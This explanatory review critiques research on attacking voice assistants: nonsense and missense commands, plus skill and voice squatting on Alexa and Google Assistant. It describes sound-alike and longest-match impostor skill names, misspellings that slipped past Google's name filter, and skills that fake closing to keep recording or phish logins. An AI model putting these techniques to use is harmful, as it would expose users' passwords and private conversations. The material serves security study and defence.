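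She concludes that retraining, unlike a software patch, closes some gaps and opens others, and nobody chooses which. These findings cover only one assistant, running software from 2018 and shortly afterwards, and a handful of commands. The success rates don't show how assistants behave in 2026, and the particular syllables are probably of little use now.

### Can the language model help an attacker?

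A language model's bias towards likely wording corrects errors when the speaker is trying to be understood, but Bispham and colleagues argue that it can also help an attacker. Once the recogniser has mistaken one non-word for part of a command, the language model assigns a higher probability to the rest of the command, so the next non-word needs to resemble its target less closely.

Invented scores show how this could happen with the non-word "voo". As before, a score closer to zero is better.

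| Preceding words | Candidate for "voo" | Acoustic score | Language score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turn light" | "blue" | −23 | −1 | −24 |
| "turn light" | "view" | −20 | −8 | −28 |
| "screen side" | "blue" | −23 | −9 | −32 |
| "screen side" | "view" | −20 | −3 | −23 |

"Voo" sounds more like "view" in both cases, but after "turn light" the preference for a colour outweighs the sound.

The words in the table come from a pair of tests in the thesis. The Assistant transcribed "grurn thight voo" as "turn light blue" and "skurn thight voo" as "screen side view". The last two non-words are identical in both phrases, so the recogniser cannot have transcribed them from their sounds alone. Bispham takes this as confirmation that the language model affected the result.

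The Assistant also produced provisional transcripts while it processed a recording, and these give more detail. The table leaves out repeats and a few intermediate versions.

| Nonsense | Provisional transcripts, in order | Final transcript |
|---|---|---|
| "grurn thight voo" | "turn", "current", "turn my", "turn light", "turn light you" | "turn light blue" |
| "skurn thight voo" | "Sky", "turn", "turn the", "School Guide", "School Guide you" | "screen side view" |
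| "smots kai spaim" | "what's", "some", "what's on Sky", "some months cause pain", "what's my car's paint" | "what's my name" |
| "zurn tron pight" | "is there", "turn", "turn on", "Tron I", "turn on light" | "Tron ID" |

"Grurn thight voo" fits the argument well, since the recogniser produced "turn light" first and then "blue". But an early mistake in the attacker's favour does not guarantee the rest. With "skurn thight voo", the recogniser also produced "turn" early on but later dropped it, and with "zurn tron pight" it produced the entire command before dropping it.

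Given "smots kai spaim", the recogniser moved between several unrelated sentences and reached "what's my name" only after it had detected the end of the speech. The same happened in at least six of the nine successful pilot recordings for the name and the two colours. In one, "what's my phone" became "what's my name" at the last moment. The recogniser seems to have compared whole sentences, perhaps in a second pass, and favoured one that people often say to an assistant, because building each word only on the one before would not produce these changes.

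The transcripts support the broad claim that a bias toward likely wording can help an attacker. They are weaker evidence that one misheard word leads to the next, because the researchers could not switch off the language model or inspect Google's scores. A simple further test would be to play "voo" by itself, after a clearly spoken "turn light", and after other phrases, and count how often Google Assistant transcribes it as "blue" in each case.

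### Where the word boundaries moved

The method seems to preserve word boundaries. It replaces each word with one rhyme, so "turn off light" and "hurn zof yight" both have three syllables in three words. The errors might be mostly consonant substitutions, as in "cocaine noodles".

The pilot's transcripts suggest that word boundaries mattered more than this. The listener who heard "hurn zof yight" as "hands off the yacht" moved the /z/ to the end of the first word. The Assistant did the same when it transcribed the recording as "turns off the light". The program had put a /z/ in front of "off", but English has no word "zoff", and adding the /z/ to "turn" makes "turns". The Assistant then turned off the light, even though "turns off the light" is not grammatical as a command.

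Other recordings show the same pattern:

| Nonsense | Assistant's transcript | What happened at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| "prurn yight swed" | "turn the lights red" | /s/ joined the word before |
| "strurn yight stred" | "turn the lights to Red" | /s/ joined the word before, and /t/ became "to" |
| "plurn splight sploo" | "turn lights blue" | /s/ joined the word before, and /p/ became /b/ |
| "purn hon klight" | "turn on light" | no clear change |

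Once the /s/ of "sploo" belongs to "lights", what remains sounds close to "blue", just as "speech" without its /s/ sounds close to "beach".

All six successful versions of the colour commands ended in a non-word that began with /s/ and another consonant, and in five of the six transcripts "light" became "lights". Many of the available non-words began this way, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. The language model may also have assigned "lights" a higher probability because people say it more often. But when the last word was "voo", which has no /s/ that could be heard as the end of "lights", the Assistant wrote "light".

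The clearest case is "hurn glight squoo", a version of "turn light blue". One listener wrote "turn the light screw", and another wrote the nonsense "hurn glights grew". The Assistant's provisional transcript was "Turn The Lights crew", and its final one was "turn the lights blue". The first listener's "light screw" and the Assistant's "lights crew" are an exact oronym, differing only in whether the word boundary falls before or after the /s/.

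The main experiment shows that an attack could work without boundary changes. Bispham synthesised each word separately and joined the recordings, so the speech sounded staccato and the boundaries were probably easier to detect. She also counted a success only if the transcript matched the command exactly. Under this rule, "turn lights blue" would have failed, and so would all six of the pilot's colour successes. Even so, about half of the fully distorted versions of "turn on light" passed.

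Bispham did not design the pilot to test word boundaries, and she changed the voice, the joins between words and the scoring at the same time. The pilot can show that Google Assistant often heard extra consonants as part of a neighbouring word, but not how many attacks would have failed if it had heard them in their original words. Measuring that would require comparing recordings such as "hurn zof yight" and "hurnz off yight", which contain the same phonemes with the boundary in a different place.

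### Correct words, wrong meaning

An assistant can also transcribe every word correctly and still carry out the wrong command. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith demonstrated this in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019) with a mock banking skill for Alexa, modelled on a real one from the American bank Capital One. They gave the skill sample requests such as "how much money do I have", but it also reported the account balance in response to "how much ice-cream do I have".

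Another successful question was "what is a three phase current balance protection relay", which uses "current" and "balance" in their electrical senses. The skill accepted it, even though it could reject requests that didn't match any of its functions well enough. "What is a currant" also worked. Alexa transcribed "currant" as "current", so this example combines a homophone error with a wrong interpretation. None of these errors requires a shifted word boundary.

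The thesis repeated the idea on a real Amazon Echo. Ten volunteers tried to write sentences that reused the words of 21 joke commands built into Alexa but had a different meaning. Of 147 valid attempts, 15 triggered the response to the original command. For example, Alexa responded to "Open the door, there's a pod in the bay" as if it were "open the pod bay door", a line based on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The successful sentences reused nearly all of the command's main words and added few new ones, while word order made little difference.

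Bispham discarded any attempt in which Alexa had transcribed a main word wrongly, which makes this a fairly clean test of interpretation and almost rules out boundary errors as the cause. She did not check how other people would understand the sentences. Some might still arouse suspicion, especially if Alexa had just answered with a joke. Failed attacks can also have consequences. In an informal test, "buy a coin for a flip" missed its target but added an item to an Amazon shopping basket.

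### Detecting nonsense

One defence is to require a closer match before the assistant acts, but, like a stricter wake-word detector, this would also reject some genuine commands. Bispham argues that no single threshold will work, because some nonsense scores higher than some genuine commands.

She proposes a second check instead. The main recogniser would transcribe the speech as usual, and a different system would then assess whether a person could plausibly have been trying to say those words. If the words failed this check, the assistant would refuse to act and warn the user aloud.

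For this she tried FlexSR, a program that helps language learners with their pronunciation. It analyses speech using 18 features linked to how people produce sounds, and draws on a theory about which variations listeners accept as the same word. It has no language model, so getting one word wrong cannot make it more likely to get the next one wrong.

For each of 14 words from the wake phrase and commands, Bispham set FlexSR to expect the real word and then played it three non-words that rhymed with it. FlexSR rejected 36 of the 42 non-words, but it also rejected seven of the 14 real words when a native speaker pronounced them, an error rate that would make a voice assistant useless.

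Extra phonemes looked more promising as a sign of a non-word. FlexSR reported an extra phoneme in seven of the 42 non-words and in none of the real words. Using only that sign would have avoided false alarms in this small test, but it would have missed the other 35 non-words.

FlexSR may also have reacted partly to the synthetic voice in this comparison, because a computer spoke all the non-words and a person spoke all the real words. The test used single words, so it does not show how word boundaries affect the result. In a whole command, the system would compare "hurn zof yight" with the transcript "turns off the light", and the /z/ in "zof" would match the end of "turns". Some of the extra phonemes that reveal nonsense in single words could therefore go unnoticed in a whole command.

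FlexSR cannot help against missense attacks, because their words are real and clearly pronounced. Bispham suggests countering them by translating the request and checking whether it still leads to the same action. In English, "I kept my balance in the current" shares two important words with "tell me the current balance", but Google's German translations of the two sentences share none, because German uses different words for a bank balance and for keeping one's balance. She compared only a few examples by hand and left out sentences that the software had translated wrongly. Mistranslations could block genuine requests in a working product, so she proposes letting users override a refusal by answering a question that an automated attacker would find difficult.

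## Skill squatting: predictable mishearings on Amazon Alexa

In skill squatting, an attacker publishes a skill under the name that an assistant tends to hear when people ask for a different skill, then waits for users to make the request. Unlike an attacker who uses nonsense commands, they don't have to play audio near anyone's device. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella et al., 2018) introduced the term and tested the idea on Alexa.

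The attack became more practical in April 2017, when Amazon stopped requiring users to enable a skill on their account before they could talk to it. After that, saying the invocation name was enough, so a single misheard name could open a skill the user had never chosen.

### Getting Alexa to return its transcripts

Alexa does not offer transcription as a service, so the researchers, at the University of Illinois, built a skill called "Record This" to test the recogniser as a black box. Alexa passes a skill's developer the text of what users say to the skill, and "Record This" sent this text back. A program opened the skill and fed it recordings one by one through Amazon's servers, and each reply contained the words Alexa had recognised.

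The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, a collection linguists made to study American accents. Sixty people, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions, each read out 188 separate words, such as "mice", "dome" and "nectarine". That would make 11,280 recordings, but the paper gives a total of 11,460 and doesn't explain the extra 180.

Alexa did not always transcribe the same file the same way, so the researchers sent each one 50 times. Over 24 hours in January 2018 they collected 572,319 transcripts, of which 68.9 per cent were correct.

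That is a low figure even for a 2018 system, mainly because the task was unusually hard. Alexa heard single words, with no context for telling homophones apart, yet "sale" for "sail" counted as an error. It did worst on short words, never transcribing "bean", "coal" or "lung" correctly, but it always got "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" right. The result can't be compared with error rates for conversation, where the surrounding words help.

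### Random and systematic errors

An attacker can exploit a mishearing only if it happens often and usually produces the same wrong word. The researchers therefore calculated how often Alexa misheard each of the 188 words and what percentage of the errors were the most common wrong transcript. Alexa misheard "boil" every time, and 94.3 per cent of those errors were "Boyle". It also misheard "unadvised" every time, but produced 147 different wrong transcripts.

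| Alexa's transcripts of the word | Does one error make up most of the mistakes? | Share of the 188 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | no | 56.4% |
| Mostly right | yes | 21.3% |
| Mostly wrong | no | 9.6% |
| Mostly wrong | yes | 12.8% (24 words) |

Kumar and colleagues call the errors in the last row systematic. In their introduction, they describe these as 12.7 per cent of the observed errors, but that figure is the share of words affected (24 out of 188). These 24 words account for at least a fifth of all the wrong transcripts, because Alexa received each of the 188 words about 3,000 times and got each of the 24 wrong more than half the time.

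The researchers then looked for a cause for each of the 24. The percentages they give for these causes are also shares of words.

| Cause | Words | Share of the 24 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phoneme differs | 10 | 41.7% | "wet" → "what", "dime" → "time" |
| Homophone | 8 | 33.3% | "sail" → "sale", "main" → "Maine" |
| No clear explanation | 3 | 12.5% | "mill" → "no", "full" → "four", "earthy" → "Fi" |
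| Compound word split in two | 2 | 8.3% | "outdoors" → "out doors", "superhighway" → "super highway" |
| Misspelling | 1 | 4.2% | "preferably" → "preferrably" |

Five of the eight homophones were names of people, places, bands or companies, such as "Outshyne" for "outshine". The researchers listened to the recordings of the three unexplained errors and heard nothing that could account for them.

### The split compounds

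"Out doors" and "super highway" are pure boundary errors, because Alexa kept all the phonemes and added a word boundary. The space barely changes the meaning of "outdoors", and few people reading the transcript would object to it. It matters to an attacker because skill names are text, so skills named "Outdoors" and "Out Doors" can belong to different developers.

In both words the extra boundary comes before a strong syllable, as the stress rule predicts. But a preference for common words such as "out" and "doors" could produce the same result, as with the dictated "On the phones".

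The count of two words out of 24 probably understates how often Alexa misplaced word boundaries, because it leaves out words that Alexa misheard in many different ways. Alexa's transcriptions of "unadvised" included "an advised", "I devised" and "hundred biased", all with at least one false boundary. In another test recording, Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t". The paper gives no total for errors of this kind.

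The recordings also limited which boundary errors could occur, because each contained only one word. Alexa could add a boundary within the word, but there was no boundary between words for it to miss or move. It could not have confused "a name" with "an aim", for example, or joined the end of one word to the start of the next.

### "Cat facts" and "cat fax"

In a magazine version of the study, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) explain the attack with a real skill called "cat facts". A user says "Alexa, tell me some cat facts". Alexa commonly mishears "facts" as "fax", so an attacker publishes a skill called "cat fax", and the user's request opens that one instead. As a joke in their conference slides, users of the real skill hear that a group of cats is a clowder, while users of the false one hear that it is a murder.

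English speakers often drop the /t/ of "facts" when they talk at normal speed, which makes the word a homophone of "fax". The boundary after "cat" doesn't move, so the example doesn't depend on it.

The researchers compare skill squatting to typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelt version of a popular web address and waits for people to make that typo. Skill squatting, by contrast, can send users to the wrong skill even when they say the name perfectly.

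"Cat fax" was already in Amazon's store and was not part of the researchers' experiments. It came from a different developer than "cat facts", and more than 30 other skills were also called "Cat Facts". The researchers found no clear evidence that anybody had chosen such a name to mislead people. Still, one customer who wanted facts about the rock band Phish from a skill called "Phish Geek" complained in a review of hearing that some fish have fangs. That fact probably came from another skill, "Fish Geek".

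A more serious example uses the American Express skill, which people open by saying "Amex". Alexa had often transcribed "accelerate" as "Xcelerate", which gave Kumar and colleagues the idea of trying a skill called "Am X". They report that Alexa opened it instead of the real skill every time, but they don't say how many times they tried.

If a customer has not signed in, the real "Amex" skill sends a login card to the customer's phone. A false skill called "Am X" could send a nearly identical card and collect the password. The two names have the same phonemes and differ only in the word boundary in the middle of "Am X". The most harmful attack in the study therefore uses an exact oronym, even though boundary errors were among the rarest in its main results.

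### Testing the attack

Alexa may transcribe a skill's name wrongly and still open the right skill. To measure how often these errors open the wrong one, Kumar and colleagues randomly divided the 60 speakers into two groups of 30. The first group's recordings produced a list of 27 words with systematic errors, slightly different from the original 24. For each word, the researchers created two skills, one named after the word and one named after Alexa's usual mistake, such as "Boil" and "Boyle". They then used the second group's recordings to make requests like "Alexa, ask Boil hello", repeating each request five times.

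| How often the wrong skill opened | Pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | "Coal"/"Call", "Lung"/"Lang", "Sell"/"Cell" |
| 53% to 97% | 15 | "Sail"/"Sale" (95.0%), "Outdoors"/"Out Doors" (71.0%) |
| 3% to 27% | 7 | "Superhighway"/"Super Highway" (19.7%), "Main"/"Maine" (3.1%) |
| Never | 2 | "Boil"/"Boyle", "Loud"/"Louder" |

The paper's headline result is that 25 of the 27 pairs worked, or 92.6 per cent (91.7 in the introduction). A pair counted as working if the wrong skill opened even once in about 150 requests, so "Maine" counts as a success. Eighteen pairs, or two thirds, worked more than half the time.

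"Louder" failed because it is also a built-in command, so Alexa turned up the volume. Amazon's *Steps to Avoid Overlaps When Choosing an Invocation Name* (2021) warns honest developers about the same problem, for example with names that resemble a request for the weather.

Alexa transcribed nearly every recording of "boil" as "Boyle", yet it never opened the skill of that name, and the researchers could not explain why. The mismatch was smaller for "bean", which Alexa never transcribed correctly but which opened the skill "Been" only 17.8 per cent of the time. Alexa may have favoured the names of registered skills when it interpreted a request. If so, registering "Boil" would have made "boil" a more likely transcript than it was in the first experiment. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the pairs that worked every time, which is that Alexa had only a limited set of skill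 names to choose from.

The paper reports no test with only the genuine skill registered, so it is hard to tell how much difference the attacker's skill made. If Alexa always heard "Coal" as "call", people might have been unable to open a skill named "Coal" anyway, and its developer would probably have noticed and picked another name. The most useful targets for an attacker are names that Alexa usually gets right until a competing skill is registered, and "Amex" may have been one of them.

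### From 188 words to the whole store

Only 11 of the 24 words appeared in skill names in Amazon's store, which gave the researchers 31 possible targets. They proposed names such as "Test Your Lock" for "Test Your Luck" and "Boyle an Egg" for "Boil an Egg", but did not test them. Some seem doubtful, because a language model should assign a much higher probability to "boil an egg" than to "Boyle an egg", and the speakers had read "boil" by itself, without that context.

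To find more targets, the researchers worked out which phonemes Alexa confused. If "luck" becomes "lock", then "duck" may become "dock". Their program lined up the phonemes of each word with those of Alexa's transcript, recorded the differences it could attribute to a single phoneme, and applied those changes to new words. When a change produced another English word, the program predicted that Alexa would transcribe that word instead.

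The researchers checked the predictions on recordings from Forvo, a website where volunteers pronounce words. The program predicted errors for 12,869 words, and Alexa made one of the predicted errors for 3,606 of them (about 28 per cent). On the same basis, the researchers estimated that 72.5 per cent of the skills in the store might be open to squatting. That estimate is speculative, since most of the individual predictions had failed and nobody tested the skills.

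This method reveals little about word boundaries, because the program looked for a single English word that matched the altered string. It could turn "should" into "showed", but it could not predict that "unadvised" would become "an advised".

### Targeting an accent or a gender

For some words, Alexa made systematic errors only with speakers from certain regions, or only with men or only with women. An attacker could use such a word to reach mostly that group. Kumar and colleagues call this spear skill squatting, after spear phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to chosen people.

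They found 11 words that Alexa misheard systematically in just one of the six regions, and 12 that it misheard systematically for one gender. They again created pairs of skills and compared the success rate in the target group with the overall rate. The difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 11 regional words and 10 of the 12 gendered ones. These are some of the pairs:

| Said | Wrong skill | Target group | Success in group | Success overall | Significant? |
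|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fade" | "Feed" | Mid-Atlantic | 59.0% | 14.7% | yes |
| "towel" | "Tell" | men | 83.8% | 46.6% | yes |
| "rip" | "Rap" | women | 97.9% | 66.7% | yes |
| "outdoors" | "Out Doors" | women | 69.5% | 41.5% | yes |
| "mighty" | "My T." | West | 20.0% | 4.1% | yes |
| "accuser" | "Who's There" | Midland | 26.0% | 4.9% | yes |
| "malfunction" | "No Function" | Mid-Atlantic | 36.0% | 27.5% | no |

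The last four pairs add a word boundary. "Mighty" and "My T." are an exact oronym, and splitting the word changes its meaning, unlike splitting "outdoors" into "out doors". Juncture should distinguish them, since most Americans tap the /t/ in "mighty" but not in the letter T. Alexa still opened "My T." for one in five requests from Western speakers. The other two pairs change several sounds as well as the boundary, so it's unclear which change mattered more.

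Precise targeting looks difficult on these figures. "Rap" reached nearly all the women, but with an overall rate of 66.7 per cent, it also caught many men. "My T." was more selective but missed four fifths of the targeted requests.

The regional results also rest on ten speakers per region. Repeating each person's request tests how consistently Alexa handles that voice but adds no new voices, so one or two people with an unusual pronunciation could change a region's rate considerably. Success rates varied between experiments. "Out Doors" opened 71.0 per cent of the time in the main test and 41.5 per cent overall in the gender test. The corresponding rates for the pair "heal" and "He'll" were 96.4 and 34.9 per cent. The paper doesn't discuss these gaps.

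### Would it work in the public store?

The researchers ran every attack in Amazon's developer environment, because publishing the skills could have misled real customers. They acknowledge that the public store might behave differently. Their program also sent audio files straight to Amazon's servers, so the results don't include the effects of a room, a microphone or background noise. Noise would probably cause more mishearings, but it might make them less predictable.

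The invocation names were also shorter than a published skill would usually need. Amazon's *Design the Invocation Name for Your Skill* tells developers not to use one-word names unless the word is unique to their brand. All but two of the 27 pairs of genuine and false names consisted of single words, most of them ordinary ones like "Coal" and "Sale". The extra words in a longer name would give Alexa more context.

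Tom's Guide's *Alexa's Alarming New Security Hole May Not Have a Fix* reports that Amazon told the news site Ars Technica it had "measures in place" but did not describe them. Adam Bates, one of the researchers, told the same site that no single patch would solve the problem, because every system that learns to process language makes errors.

Amazon said more about a related study, in which Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) did submit squatting skills to Amazon and Google. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *The Voice Ecosystems’ Emerging Security Threats*, Amazon said it reviewed the security of skills before certifying them, and rejected or removed skills when it detected this behaviour.

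Kumar and colleagues recommend that Amazon compare the words and phonemes of each new skill's name with those of existing skills before approving it. To catch boundary errors, the comparison would have to ignore spaces. A word-by-word check would not match "Amex" with "Am X", even though their full phoneme strings are identical. Ignoring spaces would also flag innocent names like "Fish Geek", so someone would still have to judge which names were a threat.

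In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues later tested similar names in the public store. They chose 36 pairs of existing skills whose names differed in spelling, punctuation, spacing or the use of a homophone. Using a synthetic voice, they asked an Amazon Echo for one skill in each pair from one account and for the other from a second account. For 28 pairs, both requests opened the same skill, and for the other eight, Alexa found no matching skill.

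Standard spellings usually won, as with "snake facts" over "snek facts". Six of the pairs differed only in spacing, and the joined version won in five. The exception was "world war two facts", which beat "worldwar two facts". This preference for joined versions is the reverse of what happened to "outdoors" in 2018, when Alexa preferred the split version. It suggests that an attacker who splits a familiar compound would usually lose to the genuine skill.

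The newer test differed from the older one, and six pairs read by one kind of synthetic voice are weak evidence against results from 30 human speakers. Its skill names were whole phrases, and Alexa's software had had more than two years to change. The skills also differed in popularity. When Lentzsch and colleagues compared skills with identical names, Alexa was much more likely to open the one with more ratings, so it may have opened a skill with a joined name partly because more people already used that skill. They found no systematic malicious squatting in the store, though they note that Amazon's countermeasures could have removed it before they looked.

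Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant as Alexa+, which uses large language models and gives companies new ways to connect their services (Yoshitake, 2025, *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*). Aiir, which makes skills for radio stations, warns on its support page *Skills on Alexa+* that its existing skills appear not to work on devices that have switched to the new version. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2018 experiments on Alexa+, so it is unknown whether asking for "Amex" could still open "Am X".

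## Voice squatting: where a voice app's name ends

A customer of the bank Capital One might say "Alexa, open Capital One please". If somebody has registered a skill called "Capital One Please", Alexa can open that skill instead of the bank's, even when it transcribes every word correctly and puts every word boundary in the right place. The error is in where the name ends, because Alexa treats "please" as part of the skill's name.

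*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019) describes both this attack and the sound-alike attack that Kumar and colleagues had discovered independently, and calls both voice squatting.

The two methods exploit different stages of the assistant. A sound-alike name, such as "capital won" for "capital one", depends on the recogniser transcribing the wrong words. A longer name, such as "capital one please", works even with a perfect transcript because it exploits how the assistant identifies which words are the name. An attacker can also combine the methods with a name like "Capital One Police", which might catch users who say "Capital One, please" and look less suspicious to whoever reviews new skills.

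| Genuine name | Competing name | What differs | Boundary affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital one" | "capital won" | spelling only | none |
| "smart cap" | "smart gap" | one consonant | none |
| "rent Europe" | "read your app" | several sounds, and "Europe" becomes two words | between words |
| "capital one" | "capital one please" | a word after the name | end of the name |
| "dog fact" | "me a dog fact" | words before the name | start of the name |

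### The longest match wins

To open a skill by name, a user says the wake word, then a trigger phrase such as "open", "ask" or "talk to", and the invocation name. Nothing in the sentence marks where the name ends. Zhang and colleagues concluded from the behaviour of Alexa and Google Assistant that both looked for the longest registered name that matched the user's words.

Suppose the transcript is "open capital one please". The assistant recognises "open" as a trigger phrase and looks for the longest skill name that matches the words after it. If only the bank has registered a skill, the longest match is "capital one", "please" is left over, and the bank's skill opens. If an attacker has also registered "capital one please", that name matches three words instead of two, so the attacker's skill opens.

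The rule is sensible because someone who says "tell me funny cat facts" probably wants the skill called "funny cat facts", not "cat facts". If Alexa preferred the shorter match, nobody could open the first skill while the second existed. Human listeners also favour longer matches, hearing "captain" and not "cap". But they also know that "please" is rarely part of a name, and the rule takes no account of this because it only counts matching words.

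A speaker may pause slightly before "please" or say it in a different tone, and a person would hear that the name has ended. These cues could help the assistant only if it kept them in addition to the transcript, and a comparison of written names can't use them.

### What people say to open a skill

The longer name is useful to an attacker only if people say the extra words in it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 smart speaker owners, 105 with an Amazon Echo and 51 with a Google Home. More than 85 per cent said they had used natural phrases to open a skill, not only plain commands such as "open Sleep Sounds".

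| Phrase | Echo owners | Google Home owners |
|---|---|---|
| "open Sleep Sounds please" | 64% | 55% |
| "play some Sleep Sounds" | 42% | 35% |
| "open Sleep Sounds for me" | 30% | 25% |
| "open my Sleep Sounds" | 29% | 20% |
| "open Sleep Sounds app" | 26% | 20% |
| "open the Sleep Sounds" | 20% | 14% |

People chose these phrases from a list, and the researchers worried that seeing "please" there had prompted some of them to say they used it. So they also asked participants to write their own examples for the skills they used most. Half of the Echo owners who gave valid examples included "please" at least once, as did 41 per cent of the Google Home owners. These are still reports of what people think they say, and recordings from their homes would be better evidence.

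About 28 per cent of all respondents remembered opening a skill they had not meant to open. The survey did not separate misheard names from other causes, and people who never noticed the mistake could not report it.

### Testing the longer names

The researchers picked ten skills at random from each company's store and registered four longer versions of each name. They then used synthetic voices to make requests such as "Alexa, open cat facts please".

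| Change to the name | Attack skills opened by Alexa | Attack skills opened by Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "please" at the end | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "the" at the start | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "my" at the start | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| "app" at the end | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "plese" at the end | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| "mai" at the start | not tested | 10 of 10 |

Google had apparently blocked names with certain suspicious words but had overlooked "app". Misspelling the blocked words was enough to get past the filter.

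The misspellings also complicate the matching rule. A recogniser would normally write "please", which does not match "plese", yet Google Assistant opened the skill every time. Either it compared names by sound, or registering "plese" made the recogniser more likely to write that spelling. Kumar and colleagues suspected something like the second explanation when Alexa behaved oddly with "Boil" and "Boyle".

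Ten skills per assistant is a small sample, but the attack on Alexa succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts, which is hard to put down to chance. This result is also the clearest evidence that the end of a name can matter by itself, because the synthetic voice said exactly what the attacker had registered and the attack didn't depend on Alexa mishearing anything.

### Testing names that sound alike

For the other method, Zhang and colleagues took the names of 100 skills from each store and had them read aloud by Amazon's synthetic voice, Google's synthetic voice and 20 people, 19 of them native English speakers. They played the recordings to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini from a foot away in a quiet meeting room. A helper skill that was already open received the assistant's transcript of each name.

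Each synthetic voice read the names both alone and after "open". The human speakers always said "open" first, because the assistants did so badly with names alone.

| Assistant | Voice | Correct, name alone | Correct, after "open" | Skills misheard every time, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon's | 54% | 75% | 17 |
| Alexa | Google's | 67% | 79% | 17 |
| Alexa | people | – | 43% | 45 |
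| Google Assistant | Amazon's | 81% | 92% | 7 |
| Google Assistant | Google's | 88% | 95% | 4 |
| Google Assistant | people | – | 90% | 6 |

The low figure of 54 per cent therefore applies to saying a bare name with no verb, which few users would do. Adding "open" roughly halved the errors, perhaps because it made the recogniser more likely to interpret the next words as a name. The paper's text gives overall error rates for synthetic speech of 30 per cent for Alexa and 9 per cent for Google Assistant. Those figures match the share of skills that each assistant misheard at least once after "open". Counted by recording instead of by skill, the rates were about 23 and 7 per cent.

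Alexa had much more trouble with human voices than with synthetic ones, though part of the gap in the last column comes from the method. Each person said each name twice, while the synthetic voices had five recordings per name, so two recognition errors were enough for a human speaker's name to count as misheard every time. The result also depended on who was speaking. The 2018 preprint, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, used only five speakers, and Alexa misheard an average of 31 names every time, compared with 45 in the later version. Google Assistant's average was 6 in both versions.

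A misheard name normally still opened the right skill if the transcript was close to the real name and nobody had registered the misheard version. The Illinois study left open whether users could have reached the genuine skills before an attacker arrived. At least some of them could, so a transcription error that had been harmless led to the wrong skill only after the attacker registered the misheard name.

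The researchers registered the names that an assistant had misheard every time, then made each original request five more times in the companies' test environments. With synthetic voices, Alexa opened 22 of 34 attack skills and Google Assistant opened 6 of 11. (The counts are slightly inconsistent. For one set, the paper reports 63 launches of 12 skills on Alexa, but five requests per skill allow at most 60. The 12 may leave out a skill that opened only occasionally.) With human speakers, the researchers tested five vulnerable names per person, and more than half of the attack skills opened every time.

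Three of the misheard names appear in the paper. Google Assistant turned "entrematic opener" into "intra Matic opener", "rent Europe" opened "read your app", and "Florida snake quiz" opened "Florida state quiz". The first two errors add a word boundary before a strong syllable but also change some of the sounds. The third leaves the word boundaries unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of their successes followed each pattern, so the share that depended on word boundaries is unknown.

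### Five skills in Amazon's store

A real attacker would have to get past reviewers at Amazon and Google. Zhang and colleagues submitted five competing skills to Amazon, and all five passed. One was "smart gap", which sounds like the existing "smart cap". The other four competed with "Sleep and Relaxation Sounds", then the most reviewed skill in the store, which people opened by saying "sleep sounds". Google approved "walk log", a competitor to "work log".

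The four sleep skills were harmless. They played sleep sounds, as the popular skill did, but greeted users differently and offered only 9 sounds where the original had 63. A fifth skill, with the unrelated name "incredible fast sleep", served as a comparison, since people were unlikely to open it by accident. These are the results from three weeks of use:

| Invocation name | Users | Requests per user that the skill could not handle | Times per user that someone quit at once |
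|---|---|---|---|
| "sleep sounds please" | 325 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| "soothing sleep sounds" | 294 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| "the sleep sounds" | 144 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| "sleep sounds" | 109 | 1.59 | 0.51 |
| "incredible fast sleep" | 200 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

People immediately quit the competing skills five to twelve times as often as the comparison skill, as one would expect if they realized from an unfamiliar greeting that they had opened the wrong skill. More than a fifth of the requests that the competing skills could not handle were for sounds that only the popular skill had. Some users had clearly arrived by mistake, but it is harder to say how many, because a person browsing the store could have picked "soothing sleep sounds" on purpose. The competing skill with the most users was "sleep sounds please," which people are less likely to have chosen on purpose.

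The exact copy of the popular name had the fewest, perhaps because the copier could not control which of the identically named skills Alexa opened. Lentzsch and colleagues later published two skills under the same otherwise unused name. Alexa opened the newer one on all three test accounts, and still did after 12 volunteers had rated and reviewed the older one. A longer name is more dependable for an attacker, because a request can match it better than it matches the genuine skill's name.

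Once open, an impostor skill could ask for a home address or phone number, or send a card with a false customer service number to the user's phone. It could also pretend to close. Alexa passed the word "stop" to the running skill and relied on the skill to shut itself down, and 91 per cent of Alexa users in the survey said "stop" to end a skill. A dishonest skill could answer "Goodbye", play a silent recording and keep receiving transcripts of whatever people said next. Zhang and colleagues kept such a skill open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant while nobody spoke. Reviewers would have struggled to prevent this because a skill runs on its developer's server, where the developer can change it after approval.

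The researchers reported both problems to Amazon and Google in February 2018. They say both companies acknowledged that the problems were new and serious, and met with the researchers several times over the following months. By May, Amazon had started to detect empty recordings but still could not stop squatting.

### Looking for squatters

Attackers are hard to find in a store of many thousands of skills, because an innocent developer may choose a name like another skill's, and only a skill's developer can see what it does with its data. Researchers have therefore counted suspicious names, which is easier but gives weaker evidence of attacks.

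Zhang and colleagues scanned 19,670 third-party Alexa skills in November 2017. They looked for longer names by adding 11 beginnings (such as "my") and 6 endings (such as "please") from their survey to each skill's name and checking whether the result sounded like another skill. For 345 skills, or 1.8 per cent, the store already contained a skill whose name was pronounced the same as one of these longer versions. Allowing a small difference in sound raised the number to 938. Their headline figure of 4,718 skills at risk also includes skills with identically spelt names. Without those, it falls to 2,630.

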